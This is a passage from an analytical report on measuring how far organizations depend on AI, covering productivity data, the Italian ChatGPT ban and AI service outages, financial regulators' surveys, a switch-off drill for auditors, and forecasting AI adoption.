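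The study found that early-career employment also fell in Danish occupations exposed to AI, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. The American study, which identified adopters by whether they hired AI integrators, found a larger fall at adopters. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a much weaker test of adoption than hiring someone to build AI into the work, which may explain part of the difference.

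Humlum and Vestergaard measured pay and hours, but they could not test whether adopters produced more because the company accounts available to them ended in 2022. If an accounting firm's staff handled 5% more clients in the same hours for the same pay, the study would show no effect. It would also miss changes that affected users and non-users equally.

Work did change in ways that payroll records do not capture. About 8% of chatbot users took on new tasks where employers did not promote chatbots, compared with roughly 17% where employers did. Of the new AI-related tasks, 35% involved checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and another 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace. Some of this work resembles the uncounted investment in a productivity J-curve, but some of it is ongoing. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work because of AI, largely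 from monitoring and responding to their students' use of it.

### How much of US growth comes from AI?

US productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but no faster than its long-run average. The longer-run rates come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Early 1947 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |
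| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

U.S. productivity growth has not risen in step with AI use, although news reports often connect strong quarters with AI. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* attributed a 4.9% annualized rise in 2025 to heavy business investment in AI. But Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the acceleration to the start of 2023 and puts growth from then until late 2025 at 2.7% a year. In 2023, fewer than 5% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, when many more did, productivity grew more slowly, at 2.1%.

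Workers' estimates give a rough idea of what AI could have added to productivity. In the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, the extra time workers would have needed without generative AI rose from 1.4% of all work hours in late 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. If workers had turned all the saved time into output, productivity would have risen by about 0.8% over 18 months, or roughly half a percentage point a year, which is a quarter of recent productivity growth. AI's actual contribution could be smaller, because people do not turn every saved minute into output, or larger, because the survey doesn't cover AI that runs without a worker.

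An effect of half a point is hard to find in the quarterly figures. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the latest annualized rate, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics often revises such numbers by as much as AI might plausibly add in a year:

- For the first quarter of 2026, it first published growth of 0.8%, cut this to 0.3% in June, as Quartz (2026) reported, and by September was showing 0.8% again.
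- For the second quarter, it reported 1.4% in September, but the figure had risen to 2.1% by November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026).
- In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its productivity figures for 2024 and 2025 because it had lowered its estimate of hours worked. Its estimate of output had not changed.

Comparing industries avoids some of this noise. Highfill and Samuels, economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compared 61 industries before and after the end of 2021. In the industries that used AI most, TFP growth was about two percentage points a year higher than expected from earlier trends and other industries. This is the most favorable official evidence for an effect of AI, but it is sensitive to how industries are classified. When the economists used AI use in 2018 instead of 2022, which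 only replaced education with finance in the high-use group, the estimate fell to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

Two points is also too large to be mostly an effect of AI. The data end in 2023, and only 5.2% of companies reported using AI in 2022. Even if AI users produced a fifth of the output in the high-use industries, their TFP would have had to grow more than ten points a year faster than other firms' to raise the industry's average growth by two points. The high-use group also includes companies that make AI, and their growth is weak evidence of gains among their customers.

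### Four explanations for weak effects

Experiments have found large productivity gains in particular jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites gains of 14% to 15% in customer support and 26% in software development, but describes the evidence for the whole economy as "early and mixed." There are four main explanations for the difference between these results and the economy-wide evidence, and they lead to different predictions about firms that adopt AI.

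| Explanation | Measured productivity by years since adoption | Spending on reorganization | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use is shallow | Little change in any year until use deepens | Low | Little change |
| Gains are delayed | Flat or lower at first, higher later | High, before the gains | Little change or more at first, then fewer per unit of output |
| Gains are mismeasured | Too low at first and too high later, while true productivity rises steadily | High, with much of it recorded as cost | Little change, as staff build processes instead of products |
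| Slack or quality absorbs the savings | Flat even after many years | Can be high or low | Paid hours stay the same, though each task needs less time |

The Danish result rules out large, rapid savings in paid labor. But it does little to show which of the four explanations are correct, because all four are consistent with hours staying about the same in the first few years.

Spending on reorganization is a better way to distinguish delayed or mismeasured gains from shallow use, because gains can be delayed or mismeasured in this way only if a firm has invested in changing its work. In the Census Bureau's survey in the winter of 2025–26, 64% of AI-using firms had changed nothing to accommodate AI, and only 15% had built new workflows. A company that has changed nothing is not in the dip of a J-curve, because it has no investment that could pay off later. For most adopters, shallow use is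 the better explanation. It is also consistent with evidence that people use AI in a small share of their work hours and that most executives report no effect on productivity.

The factories McElheran and colleagues studied had lower productivity at first, and the survivors later grew faster, as expected if gains are delayed. If generative AI works the same way, the 15% that built new workflows should pull ahead of other adopters over the next few years. To test this, researchers need to know when each firm changed its process, which could be years after it bought a license.

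Mismeasurement probably hides some investment at these firms, but there is no good estimate of how much. Stanford HAI puts global corporate investment in AI at $582 billion in 2025, more than double the previous year. That figure includes mergers and mostly covers money going into AI companies. It would not include an insurer's spending on retraining its claims staff, so multiplying it by $2.70 or $4.10 would not estimate uncounted investment. Free or improved digital products may also cause measurement error, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite earlier work that found this error too small to explain the productivity slowdown before AI.

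The Danish survey asked chatbot users what they did with the time they saved. Most (85%) said they did other tasks, about 30% said they spent longer on the task that AI had sped up, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. People may not like to admit to taking breaks, but the answers give little support to the idea that most of the saved time goes to slack. There is more support for the idea that workers use it to improve the quality of their work. If a marketing employee spends the saved hour polishing the same advertisement, the advertisement gets better, but statisticians may not detect the improvement.

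Workers who spend the time AI saves them on other tasks should produce more, unless those tasks are worth little or exist because of AI. For example, a recruiter might save an hour by drafting advertisements with a chatbot, then spend it reading applications that candidates wrote with chatbots. The recruiter is still working for that hour, but measured productivity does not rise. The survey does not show how common this is.

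### What weak productivity growth implies for dependence

An organization can depend on AI that has not raised its productivity. For example, the bank that replaced its fraud filter with an equally good model depends on that model because it scrapped the old filter. But a productivity gain does set a minimum for operational dependence, D(T).

Let *P* be the share by which AI raised output with the same staff and equipment. If the organization cannot do better without AI than it did before adopting it, then

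D(T) ≥ *P* ÷ (1 + *P*).

Productivity data can set a lower limit on dependence but not an upper one, because the loss from removing AI also depends on how much of the old method survives. A 25% gain implies dependence of at least 20%, while a gain of zero is consistent with any level of dependence. The factory owner who replaced a steam engine with one electric motor may have gained little output at first, but if the owner then scrapped the engine, a power cut would have stopped every machine.

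Dependence on AI may rise while productivity falls. In McElheran and colleagues' study, older plants lost the most productivity after adopting AI, and they also cut staff and abandoned practices that had helped people run production without it. Nobody measured what those plants would lose if their AI failed, but they seem to have become less able to run without it before they gained anything from it.

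Ordinary productivity growth is good evidence that AI has not yet made most of the economy much more productive, but it is weak evidence against widespread dependence on AI. It is some evidence because firms that gain a lot from AI have more reason to reorganize around it and let their old methods lapse. But firms also let old methods lapse for other reasons, such as a supplier no longer maintaining the earlier software. Whether a firm still has that software, and staff who know how to run it, is much better evidence about its dependence than its output per hour.

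## How can dependence be tested?

The most direct way to test whether an organization depends on AI is to take the AI away and measure what happens. Few companies volunteer for this, but researchers have measured how much people's work suffered when one government blocked a popular chatbot and when AI suppliers' systems failed, which has happened thousands of times.

### A month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on April 1, 2023, and lifted the ban about four weeks later. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) followed more than 36,000 people in Italy, Austria, France and Spain who used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it began, and subtracted the change in the other countries from the change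 in Italy.

The ban did not significantly change Italian programmers' overall output. Less experienced users were about 10% *more* likely to do productive work in the first two working days after it, perhaps because the chatbot had been giving them faulty code or distracting them. The clearest loss was in closing "issues" (reported bugs and requests). On a typical day 1.4% of users closed one, and the ban lowered that share by about 0.45 percentage points, or roughly a third.

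The claim that the ban halved Italian programmers' output comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an earlier version of the 2024 paper. The halving applied only to releases, finished versions of a program that others can download, and only among users who listed an employer. It lasted two working days, and broader measures of output showed no significant change. The 2024 paper replaces the earlier version, so forecasters should not use the 50% figure.

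*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole ban, the eight weeks before it and the four weeks after. In a sample of 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal, losing ChatGPT lowered developers' coding activity by 6.4% and their use of programming languages new to them by 8.4%. When access returned, code reviews and discussions rose by 9.6%. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short a window because programmers design, write and test software over weeks.

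The two studies found conflicting results for beginners, whose coding output fell the most in the longer study. Beginners might write more code for a few days and less over a month, but the conflict could also come from the studies' different measures of output and different comparison countries.

Both averages include programmers who had never used ChatGPT. If 30% of all the programmers had used it, a 6.4% average drop would mean a drop of about 21% among users. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, so the ban tested dependence on ChatGPT rather than on AI in general.

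Financial analysts in Italy lost access too. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found that these analysts used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same company. Because both groups covered the same company, company news is unlikely to explain the difference.

The Italian evidence points to a modest loss that lasted as long as the ban. The ban was probably a poor test for lost skills, because ChatGPT was only four months old at the time and few people would have forgotten how to work without it.

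### Outages and stock trading

Trading on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below its average during eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023, according to *Accounting for AI in the stock market* (Lee), an interview with one of the researchers who measured the drop. Their study, *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025), found larger drops for companies that had just released news and for those whose shareholders included more institutions that trade frequently. This pattern would be expected if investors were using ChatGPT to digest news. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (Xiaoxue He) found a similar drop among individual investors, whose trading volume was 5.6% lower during outages.

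These results are good evidence that investors used ChatGPT, but only weak evidence that they depended on it. The exchange stayed open, and an investor who waited an hour for the chatbot may have placed the same trade that afternoon. Counting trades only during the outage treats postponed trades as lost. Some of the missing trades may also have been bad investments.

### Writing trading software and running it

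*AIDA* (Wu, 2026) compiles a public registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI and computing providers from January 2025 to October 2026. It matches these outages to activity on Ethereum, a public digital ledger on which automated programs trade cryptocurrencies. The ledger records when new trading programs are released and when existing ones trade, so one dataset can test whether AI matters for building the software, running it, or both.

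The table shows the estimated effect of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI on the number of accounts releasing a new trading program.

| Day | Accounts releasing a program, as a share of normal |
|---|---|
| Day of the disruption | 67% |
| One day later | 82% |
| Two days later | 66% |
| Three days later | 123% |

Over the first three days, releases fell short by a total of 85% of a normal day's releases. The fourth day made up 23% of a normal day, leaving a net loss of 62% of a day, or about 15% of the normal four-day total. The figures for the second and fourth days could be due to chance, so it is uncertain how much of the lost work people made up. The same operators released other kinds of programs at close to the normal rate, so these were not simply slow days.

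Programs already running kept trading. Arbitrage, which profits from price differences between markets, ran at 99% of its normal rate during outages. Liquidations, in which a program repays part of a risky loan and takes the collateral at a discount, were far below normal in most comparisons. Wu could not explain the drop in liquidations, though its timing did not match the start and end of outages well.

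The steady trading is weak evidence about other automated businesses. Trading programs have to act within milliseconds, and a cloud-based language model takes seconds to answer, so it couldn't place these trades. At the hypothetical insurer, by contrast, a model settles 800 of the 1,000 daily claims, and an outage would stop those decisions immediately.

### What short failures leave out

Most outages are short enough to wait out. Wu's registry includes 303 disruptions at Anthropic and 175 at OpenAI that affected developers and lasted between one hour and a day. The Anthropic disruptions averaged about three hours and the OpenAI ones about five. After such an outage, the insurer's model could clear the queue the same evening, so nobody would discover that the company has only ten spare claims handlers.

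Outages of one product also understate dependence on AI as a whole when people can switch to another. How quickly they switch is still unclear. After the Italian ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden jump in searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and in use of the anonymity network Tor. Checks by Bonabi and colleagues suggest that such workarounds and rival chatbots had little effect on their results. Wu could not observe whether programmers moved to another supplier. Cheng thinks fears of a market shutdown are unwarranted because large financial institutions already use several AI tools, but this is an expert's opinion, not a measurement of switching time.

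People may also keep some of what AI taught them. Wu describes a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept working at their faster pace when the assistant went down. For those agents, switching off the assistant reduced productivity by less than the assistant had raised it.

Other workers seem to lose skills. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a diary study in which ten frequent users in South Korea were asked to go four working days without language models. Some postponed or dropped tasks, some accepted lower-quality writing, and one responded to the slower pace by changing schedules or working overtime. A junior developer reported being unable to find bugs. One student, who had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT, would have refused to take part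 if one had been due that week.

Six of the ten were students, and the researchers had chosen people who relied heavily on these tools, so the results do not describe typical employees. But the diaries show a weakness in simply counting output. A team might finish its usual number of reports only by working late and checking less, so a test should record hours and quality as well.

None of these studies observes a company that loses its AI for months after dismissing the people who used to do the work. They mostly show brief inconvenience, with a longer but moderate loss in Italy. They do not rule out deep dependence, because they barely test the missing staff, forgotten skills and abandoned procedures that create it.

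### Signs that going back would be costly

An analyst who cannot wait for a long failure can look for conditions that would make one expensive.

| Warning sign | What to check | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| No manual fallback | Whether staff have processed real cases without the AI in the past year | A written procedure may refer to software the firm no longer has |
| No trained staff | How many current employees can do the task, and how many cases each can finish in a day | Job titles may survive after the skill has gone |
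| No second supplier | Whether the firm has run its own cases through a substitute and accepted the results | Two suppliers may rely on the same cloud company |
| AI output feeds other systems without review | Which systems stop, or act on bad data, if the output is missing or wrong | A person may approve every case without reading it |

An otherwise good fallback can fail if the last sign is present. Suppose the insurer's model attaches a risk score to each claim, and the payment software rejects any claim without one. Former handlers could still decide claims by hand, but no customer would get paid until someone changed the payment software or found another way to produce the scores.

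A second supplier helps most when people use AI through a chat window, since they can open a different chatbot. Replacing a model built into a process takes longer, because the firm has to rewrite the code that connects to it, test the new model on old cases and decide whether to accept its different mistakes. A contract with a second supplier is therefore weak evidence of a fallback until the firm has tried switching.

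The time it takes to start the fallback can matter as much as its capacity. Let *a* be the share of normal output that the organization can manage immediately, *b* the share it can manage once the fallback is running, and *s* the time needed to get there. For an outage of length *T*, longer than *s*,

D(T) = 1 − [*a* × *s* + *b* × (*T* − *s*)] ÷ *T*.

Recalling 60 former handlers would raise the insurer's output from 200 claims a day to 800. If they start at once, the insurer decides 4,000 of its normal 5,000 claims over the five days, a loss of 20%. If the same handlers first need three days to get passwords and refresher training, it decides 600 claims in those three days and 1,600 in the remaining two, a loss of 56%.

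### What financial regulators ask

Financial regulators collect some of the best data on how important AI systems are to the firms that use them. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth edition of a survey it runs with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported 75%, but the regulators warn that changes in respondents and scope limit comparisons.

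The survey also covers materiality, or how important a system is to the firm. The first three rows of the table come from Wraight (2026), *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, and the last row is derived from them.

| Share of AI systems | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly material | 16% | 7% |
| From outside suppliers, among highly material systems | 35% | 53% |
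| From outside suppliers, among all systems | 33% | 39% |
| From outside suppliers, among less material systems | 33% | 38% |

Highly material systems fell from 16% to 7% of all systems, but Wraight reports that their number rose, so the fall does not mean that firms rely on AI less. The total number of systems must have more than doubled (16 ÷ 7 ≈ 2.3), because firms added many minor ones. An adoption measure that counted all systems would have exaggerated the growth in important uses.

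Outside suppliers' share has grown most among the AI systems that firms consider highly material. In 2024 firms bought about a third of these systems and about a third of the rest. By 2026 they bought 53% of the highly material ones and 38% of the rest. But the ten firms with the most systems account for 43% of the total, so a few large banks could have driven much of this change.

Firms also know less about the systems they buy. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of suppliers' systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built. Most (81%) relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. A bank that does not understand a supplier's model will probably find it harder to replace quickly.

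DIGIT reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed AI agents. About 46% had agents that could carry out actions within fixed rules, and 2% had agents that could act broadly with little human involvement. Tech Monitor also reports a 2% figure for full autonomy from the 2024 survey, but as a share of AI applications rather than firms. The matching figures therefore don't show that autonomy stayed the same.

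An organization can depend heavily on a system with little autonomy, as the bank's automated fraud check illustrates, and a highly material system may still have a good fallback. The materiality data are most useful for choosing which systems to test.

Supplier registers come closer to recording whether firms have fallbacks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with outside technology suppliers. For services that support critical or important functions, firms use standard forms to report how easily they could replace the supplier, whether they have an exit plan, whether they have identified an alternative, and what would happen if the service stopped.

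The registers are an incomplete measure of dependence on AI. Their list of service types includes software licensing and cloud computing but not AI, so a model inside a larger software contract may not be visible. They are also based on contracts, so they can omit a model that a bank built itself and cannot do without. Regulators collect the registers but do not publish them, so outside forecasters see summaries at best.

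In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from major economies, published a report on monitoring AI adoption. It suggested measuring reliance on suppliers with indicators such as how critical a service is and how easily firms could replace it. The Board found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring and lacked common definitions and data. A shared definition of "critical" would help, since a firm that fears extra supervision has a reason to rate its systems as less important.

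### What the US federal inventory records

The US federal inventory is public, and Castellacci calls its 3,611 entries a near-census of reported applications, though the reporting rules exempt the Defense Department and intelligence agencies. Agencies state whether each application is in development or on trial, in operation, or retired. This makes the inventory more informative than a count of announcements, because readers can exclude applications that are not in use.

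Agencies also state whether an application is "high-impact." White House rules define this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. The label is based on the harm AI could do while it is working, so it doesn't measure how much an agency would lose if the AI stopped.

A forecaster who used the high-impact label to measure dependence could include models an office can do without and miss ones it needs. A model that recommends whether to approve disability benefits would count as high-impact even if caseworkers could easily decide without it. A model that sorts incoming mail might not count, though an office that had dismantled its mailroom could be unable to function without it.

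The inventory also omits what share of an agency's cases goes through each application, how much work would stop without it, and how long staff would need to restore the old method. More than half of the entries leave out where the system came from, so a reader often cannot tell whether an outside supplier could withdraw it. Three extra fields would fix much of this: the share of cases covered, the fallback, and the date when staff last used the fallback on real work.

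### A switch-off drill

An auditor with access to an organization can measure dependence directly. The procedure below suits work that comes in countable cases, such as claims, payments or customer inquiries.

1. List every AI application, including models inside purchased software, with its supplier and the process it serves. Choose the process whose failure would do the most damage, even if few employees ever log in to its model.
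2. Compare the organization's own records with the times of past outages, which suppliers' status pages and Wu's registry provide. Past failures are free tests, though mostly short ones.
3. Record a normal week, including cases finished, hours worked, errors and customers' waiting times.
4. Route a tenth of the AI's cases around it for a day. Fix anything dangerous, and agree on a level of harm at which the full drill will stop.
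5. Switch the AI off for the whole process, for longer than a queue can hide. Staff may use only the people, software and instructions that the organization has that day.
6. Note when staff noticed the failure, when they finished the first case without AI and when they reached a steady pace.
7. Calculate D(T), then switch the AI back on and time how long the backlog takes to clear.

The small trial in step 4 cannot replace the full drill. At the insurer, a tenth of the model's work is 80 claims a day. The ten former handlers can decide 100 a day, so the trial would show no loss. With the model fully off, they face 800 claims a day, and the insurer's output falls by 70%. If a full switch-off would hurt customers, the auditor can measure how many claims one handler decides in a day during the small trial and multiply by the number of handlers available. That estimate misses bottlenecks that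 appear only at full volume, such as a shortage of software licenses.

Suppose the insurer runs the full drill and decides 1,500 of its usual 5,000 claims in five days, a loss of 70%. If staff needed 50 hours each instead of their normal 40, they would have decided about 1,200 at normal hours, a loss of 76%. The auditor should also check a sample of the decisions, since staff under pressure may approve doubtful claims to keep up.

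The drill leaves a backlog of 3,500 claims. If the model can handle 500 a day on top of its usual work, it clears the backlog in seven working days. The insurer loses no claims permanently, but some customers wait more than a week for their money. The auditor should report both the 70% and the seven days. British banks and insurers can compare the result with the impact tolerance they have set for the service.

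A five-day drill cannot show what would happen over a year without AI, when the insurer could hire new handlers or lose customers. Its result also applies only to the week of the drill. If the ten former handlers resign the following year, the insurer can decide only 200 claims a day without its model, and its dependence rises from 70% to 80% although its use of AI has not changed. Repeating the drill every year and counting the people who can still do the work would detect that change.

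## How should a forecaster combine the signals?

Outsiders can rarely run a switch-off drill, so a forecaster usually has to infer an organization's dependence on AI from weaker evidence. The table compares the main types of evidence, and its last column gives the likely error from treating each type as a measure of dependence.

| Evidence | Deepest level it can show | Delay | Coverage | Ease of manipulation | Main direction of error |
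|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcements and filings | Integration, if they give checkable details | Days to a year | Mostly listed companies and AI sellers | Easy | Too high |
| Business surveys | Integration, if they ask about workflows | Weeks to months | Most of the economy, but few firms respond | Possible, with little to gain | Too low, especially for AI inside bought software |
| Worker surveys | Regular use | Months | Workers, including those with personal accounts | Possible, with little to gain | Too low for AI that runs without a worker |
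| Payment records | Access | Weeks, with later revisions | One payment company's customers | Expensive to fake | Too high for unused licenses, too low for cheap automation |
| Usage logs | Integration, if they record what triggers each call | Weeks to months | One vendor's customers | Easy where employers rank staff by use | Too high for chatbots, too low for cheap automation |
| Job postings | Integration | Sometimes ahead of deployment | Firms that recruit online | Fairly easy | Too low, since buyers of finished products need not hire |
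| Productivity data | A minimum for dependence, if output rose | Years | Whole economy | Hard | Too low |
| Outages and drills | Operational dependence | Days, once a failure occurs | Very few firms | Possible, through overtime | Too low if the failure is short |

No source both covers the whole economy and directly measures how much organizations depend on AI, so a forecaster has to choose between good evidence about a few firms and thin evidence about many.

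### Updating on one firm

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a large company depends on AI in a core process, meaning that a week without AI would cost it at least a fifth of that process's output. The forecaster starts at 10% and updates with Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds, the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no":

new odds = old odds × (share of dependent firms showing the signal ÷ share of other firms showing it).

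The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. All the numbers below are invented.

| Signal | Dependent firms showing it | Other firms showing it | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 0.11 | 10% |
| Announcement | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 0.13 | 12% |
| Paid licenses | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.20 | 17% |
| Habitual use by most staff | 60% | 15% | 4 | 0.80 | 44% |
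| Measured disruption in an outage | 50% | 5% | 10 | 8.00 | 89% |

The announcement adds little evidence because most firms that don't depend on AI make one too. The outage is the strongest signal, since few of those firms would suffer measurable disruption. But the result relies heavily on the assumption that only 5% of them would report it. If 10% would, perhaps because staff complained about a missing chatbot, the ratio is 5 and the final probability is 80%.

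A missing signal should also change the estimate. If an outage caused no measurable disruption, the ratio is 50% ÷ 95%, or about 0.53, and the estimate drops from 44% to 30%. A company that announced a strategy and bought licenses but shows no habitual use ends up at 9%, slightly below where it started. But the invented insurer has almost no habitual users and would still lose 70% of its output, so a lack of habitual use is much weaker evidence when a company processes large numbers of similar cases.

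The 10% starting point also needs a basis. In October 2026, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees told the Census Bureau they used AI, and the previous winter 15% of AI-using firms of all sizes had built new workflows for it. Multiplying the two gives 6%. That figure estimates how many large firms have integrated AI rather than how many depend on it, and it misses AI inside bought software, so any starting point from 3% to 15% would be defensible.

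### Signals that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent of each other both among dependent firms and among the rest, and company signals often aren't. Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms are dependent. If the signals are independent, 81 dependent firms and 405 others have both announced AI and bought licenses, which gives the 17% in the table. But if firms issue a press release whenever they sign a license contract, every license holder has also made an announcement. Then 90 dependent firms and 540 others show both signals, and the probability of dependence is 14%, the same as from the licenses alone.

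The error grows with the number of signals. If every firm with habitual use had also announced AI and bought licenses, only the ratio of 4 would count. The estimate after three signals would then be 31% instead of 44%, and the outage would raise it to 82% instead of 89%.

The ratio for each new signal should compare dependent firms with other firms, but only among those that already show the earlier signals. Forecasters rarely have the data for this. They can instead group signals by their probable cause and count only the strongest in each group. For example, a press release about a contract, six news stories about the release and the supplier's case study would make one group. This method may discard some information, but it prevents forecasters from counting a single contract as eight pieces of evidence.

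### How well firms predict their own adoption

Firms' own plans are a good starting point for forecasting AI use across a whole country or industry. The BTOS also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compared those expectations with the rates that businesses reported six months later. On average, the expectations were within two percentage points of the reported rates, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, though accuracy varied greatly across industries. Expectations were too high at first, then briefly too low, and more recently close.

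Two percentage points is a loose standard when only about 4% of firms use AI. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. A forecast of no growth would have been only slightly less accurate. The expectations from late 2025 were more useful. About 18% of businesses were using AI then, and more than 20% expected to be using it within six months. In the second quarter of 2026, just over 21% reported using it.

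Firms' expectations have also given early warning of a change in the pace of adoption. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, found that the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, about six months before actual use sped up. Allen's note for the Federal Reserve (2026) similarly reports that around 9% of firms planned to use AI at the start of 2025, and that adoption was in line with this by the end of June.

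Forecasts for single industries should have wider margins of error. In late 2025, firms in professional services and in finance expected their adoption rates to rise by about three percentage points, but adoption in both industries grew by more than that. Goldschlag puts the standard errors of industry rates at one to three points, so an expected rise of three points may be partly noise.

Highfill and Samuels describe the improvement as a learning curve but want a longer series to confirm it. The sample changes every year, so most of the firms that predicted well in 2025 were not the ones that had predicted badly in 2023. Predictions may have improved only because steadier growth was easier to predict. Forecasts made just before the wording changed in November 2025 have no comparable outcome, so there are few recent tests.

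A correct total also doesn't mean that individual firms predicted correctly. If four firms in a hundred plan to adopt AI and fail to, while four others adopt it unexpectedly, the forecast adoption rate is exactly right even though eight firms were wrong. The record therefore supports using firms' expectations to forecast an adoption rate six months ahead, with a margin of a few percentage points, but not relying on a particular company's plan.

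### Why this accuracy does not extend to depth

A business's prediction that it will use AI is correct if it uses AI just once in a two-week period, whereas a prediction of depth has to identify which processes will change and what the change will achieve. Highfill and Samuels provide some evidence on predicting depth. They compared the reasons early adopters gave in a Census Bureau survey for using AI in 2016–2018 with each industry's later output, inputs and productivity, and often found no clear link.

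The strongest link was for expanding the range of goods or services. Productivity later grew faster in industries where this motive was relatively common. In industries where firms more often wanted to automate labor, there was no statistically significant relative decline in labor's contribution to output growth. Those industries did use more capital and buy fewer services from other firms, so they may have automated work that contractors used to do.

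These results don't show that early AI projects failed. Few firms used AI at the time, so even large changes inside them might not be visible in an industry average, and the researchers acknowledge that their data are coarse. The projects also predate generative AI. But nothing in the study supports treating a firm's stated aim of automating a process as a forecast that the firm will do so. Executives' predictions about the next three years, such as the 0.7% fall in employment that Yotzov and colleagues reported, have no comparable track record yet.

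### What forecasting platforms ask

Forecasters have already misjudged one question about AI adoption. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the difference in the artificial intelligence (AI) model adoption rate* asked forecasters on a public website to predict OpenAI's lead over Anthropic among US businesses in April 2026, as measured by Ramp's index. The lead had been 24 points a year earlier. In one snapshot before the question closed, forecasters thought a lead of 15 to 20 points was most likely and gave Anthropic a 10% chance of being ahead.

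Anthropic came out ahead, by 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, and runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst. That snapshot of the crowd's forecast scores 1.00, worse than the 0.90 it would have scored by spreading the probability evenly over the ten possible answers. The score covers one moment, not the crowd's whole record on the question, but it illustrates how quickly vendor shares can move. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) put OpenAI's lead at 11 points in February and 4.6 in March.

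Expert panels make forecasts over longer periods. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute questions computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. The institute decides in advance how it will settle each question, and it pays for accuracy under proper scoring rules, which reward people most for stating what they believe. Even so, it dropped a question on AI use during school hours because too many panelists misread it.

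The panel's experts also expected generative AI to assist 4% of US work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, as quoted in *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*. The survey named in that question found 4.1% in late 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, so the 4% forecast for 2025 was probably too low. At the pace since late 2024, about 1.5 points a year, 8% in 2027 looks about right. Reaching 18% by mid-2030 would take nearly three points a year, almost double the current pace.

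Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* gives a median forecast that 52% of US workers will use AI daily in 2030, up from 15% in May 2026. The middle half of the combined forecast runs from 38% to 65%. The hub adds that some forecasters expect workers to overlook AI inside their ordinary software. The outcome could then depend on whether the survey lists examples.

Two other Metaculus questions are meant to measure depth. In *What percentage of businesses are using AI in five or more business functions*, ten forecasters put the 2029 figure at 63.5%. Whether that is plausible depends on who answers the survey. In the Census supplement, only about 8% of all US firms used AI in even four functions last winter, but a survey of very large companies would probably start from a much higher figure. *What percentage of business leaders will describe their deployment of AI as "mature"* (2025)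 has three forecasters and an estimate of 75.4%. It is a poor test of depth because leaders can change what they mean by "mature" even if their companies' use of AI stays the same.

None of these longer-range questions has reached its resolution date. Forecasters have a short track record on adoption rates and vendor shares, and essentially none on how deeply organizations use AI.

### Writing questions that survive a change of method

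A forecasting question about AI adoption needs the exact text of the survey question, a named data release, a rule for handling breaks in the data series, and a definition of how deep the AI use must be to count.

The answer to a forecasting question can depend on which data release it uses. Good Judgment Open specified Ramp's figures "as first reported." A month later Ramp changed its method, and Ramp (2026) reported that OpenAI had fallen 0.1 points to 39.5% in May while Anthropic had gained 2.5 points to 41%. If Ramp calculated those changes with the new method, then OpenAI had still led in April under that method, by 39.6% to 38.5%. A question that relied on "the latest data" could have had the opposite answer. Another update, described in Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines*, raised Google's rate from between 1% and 2% to about 4% by counting more API use.

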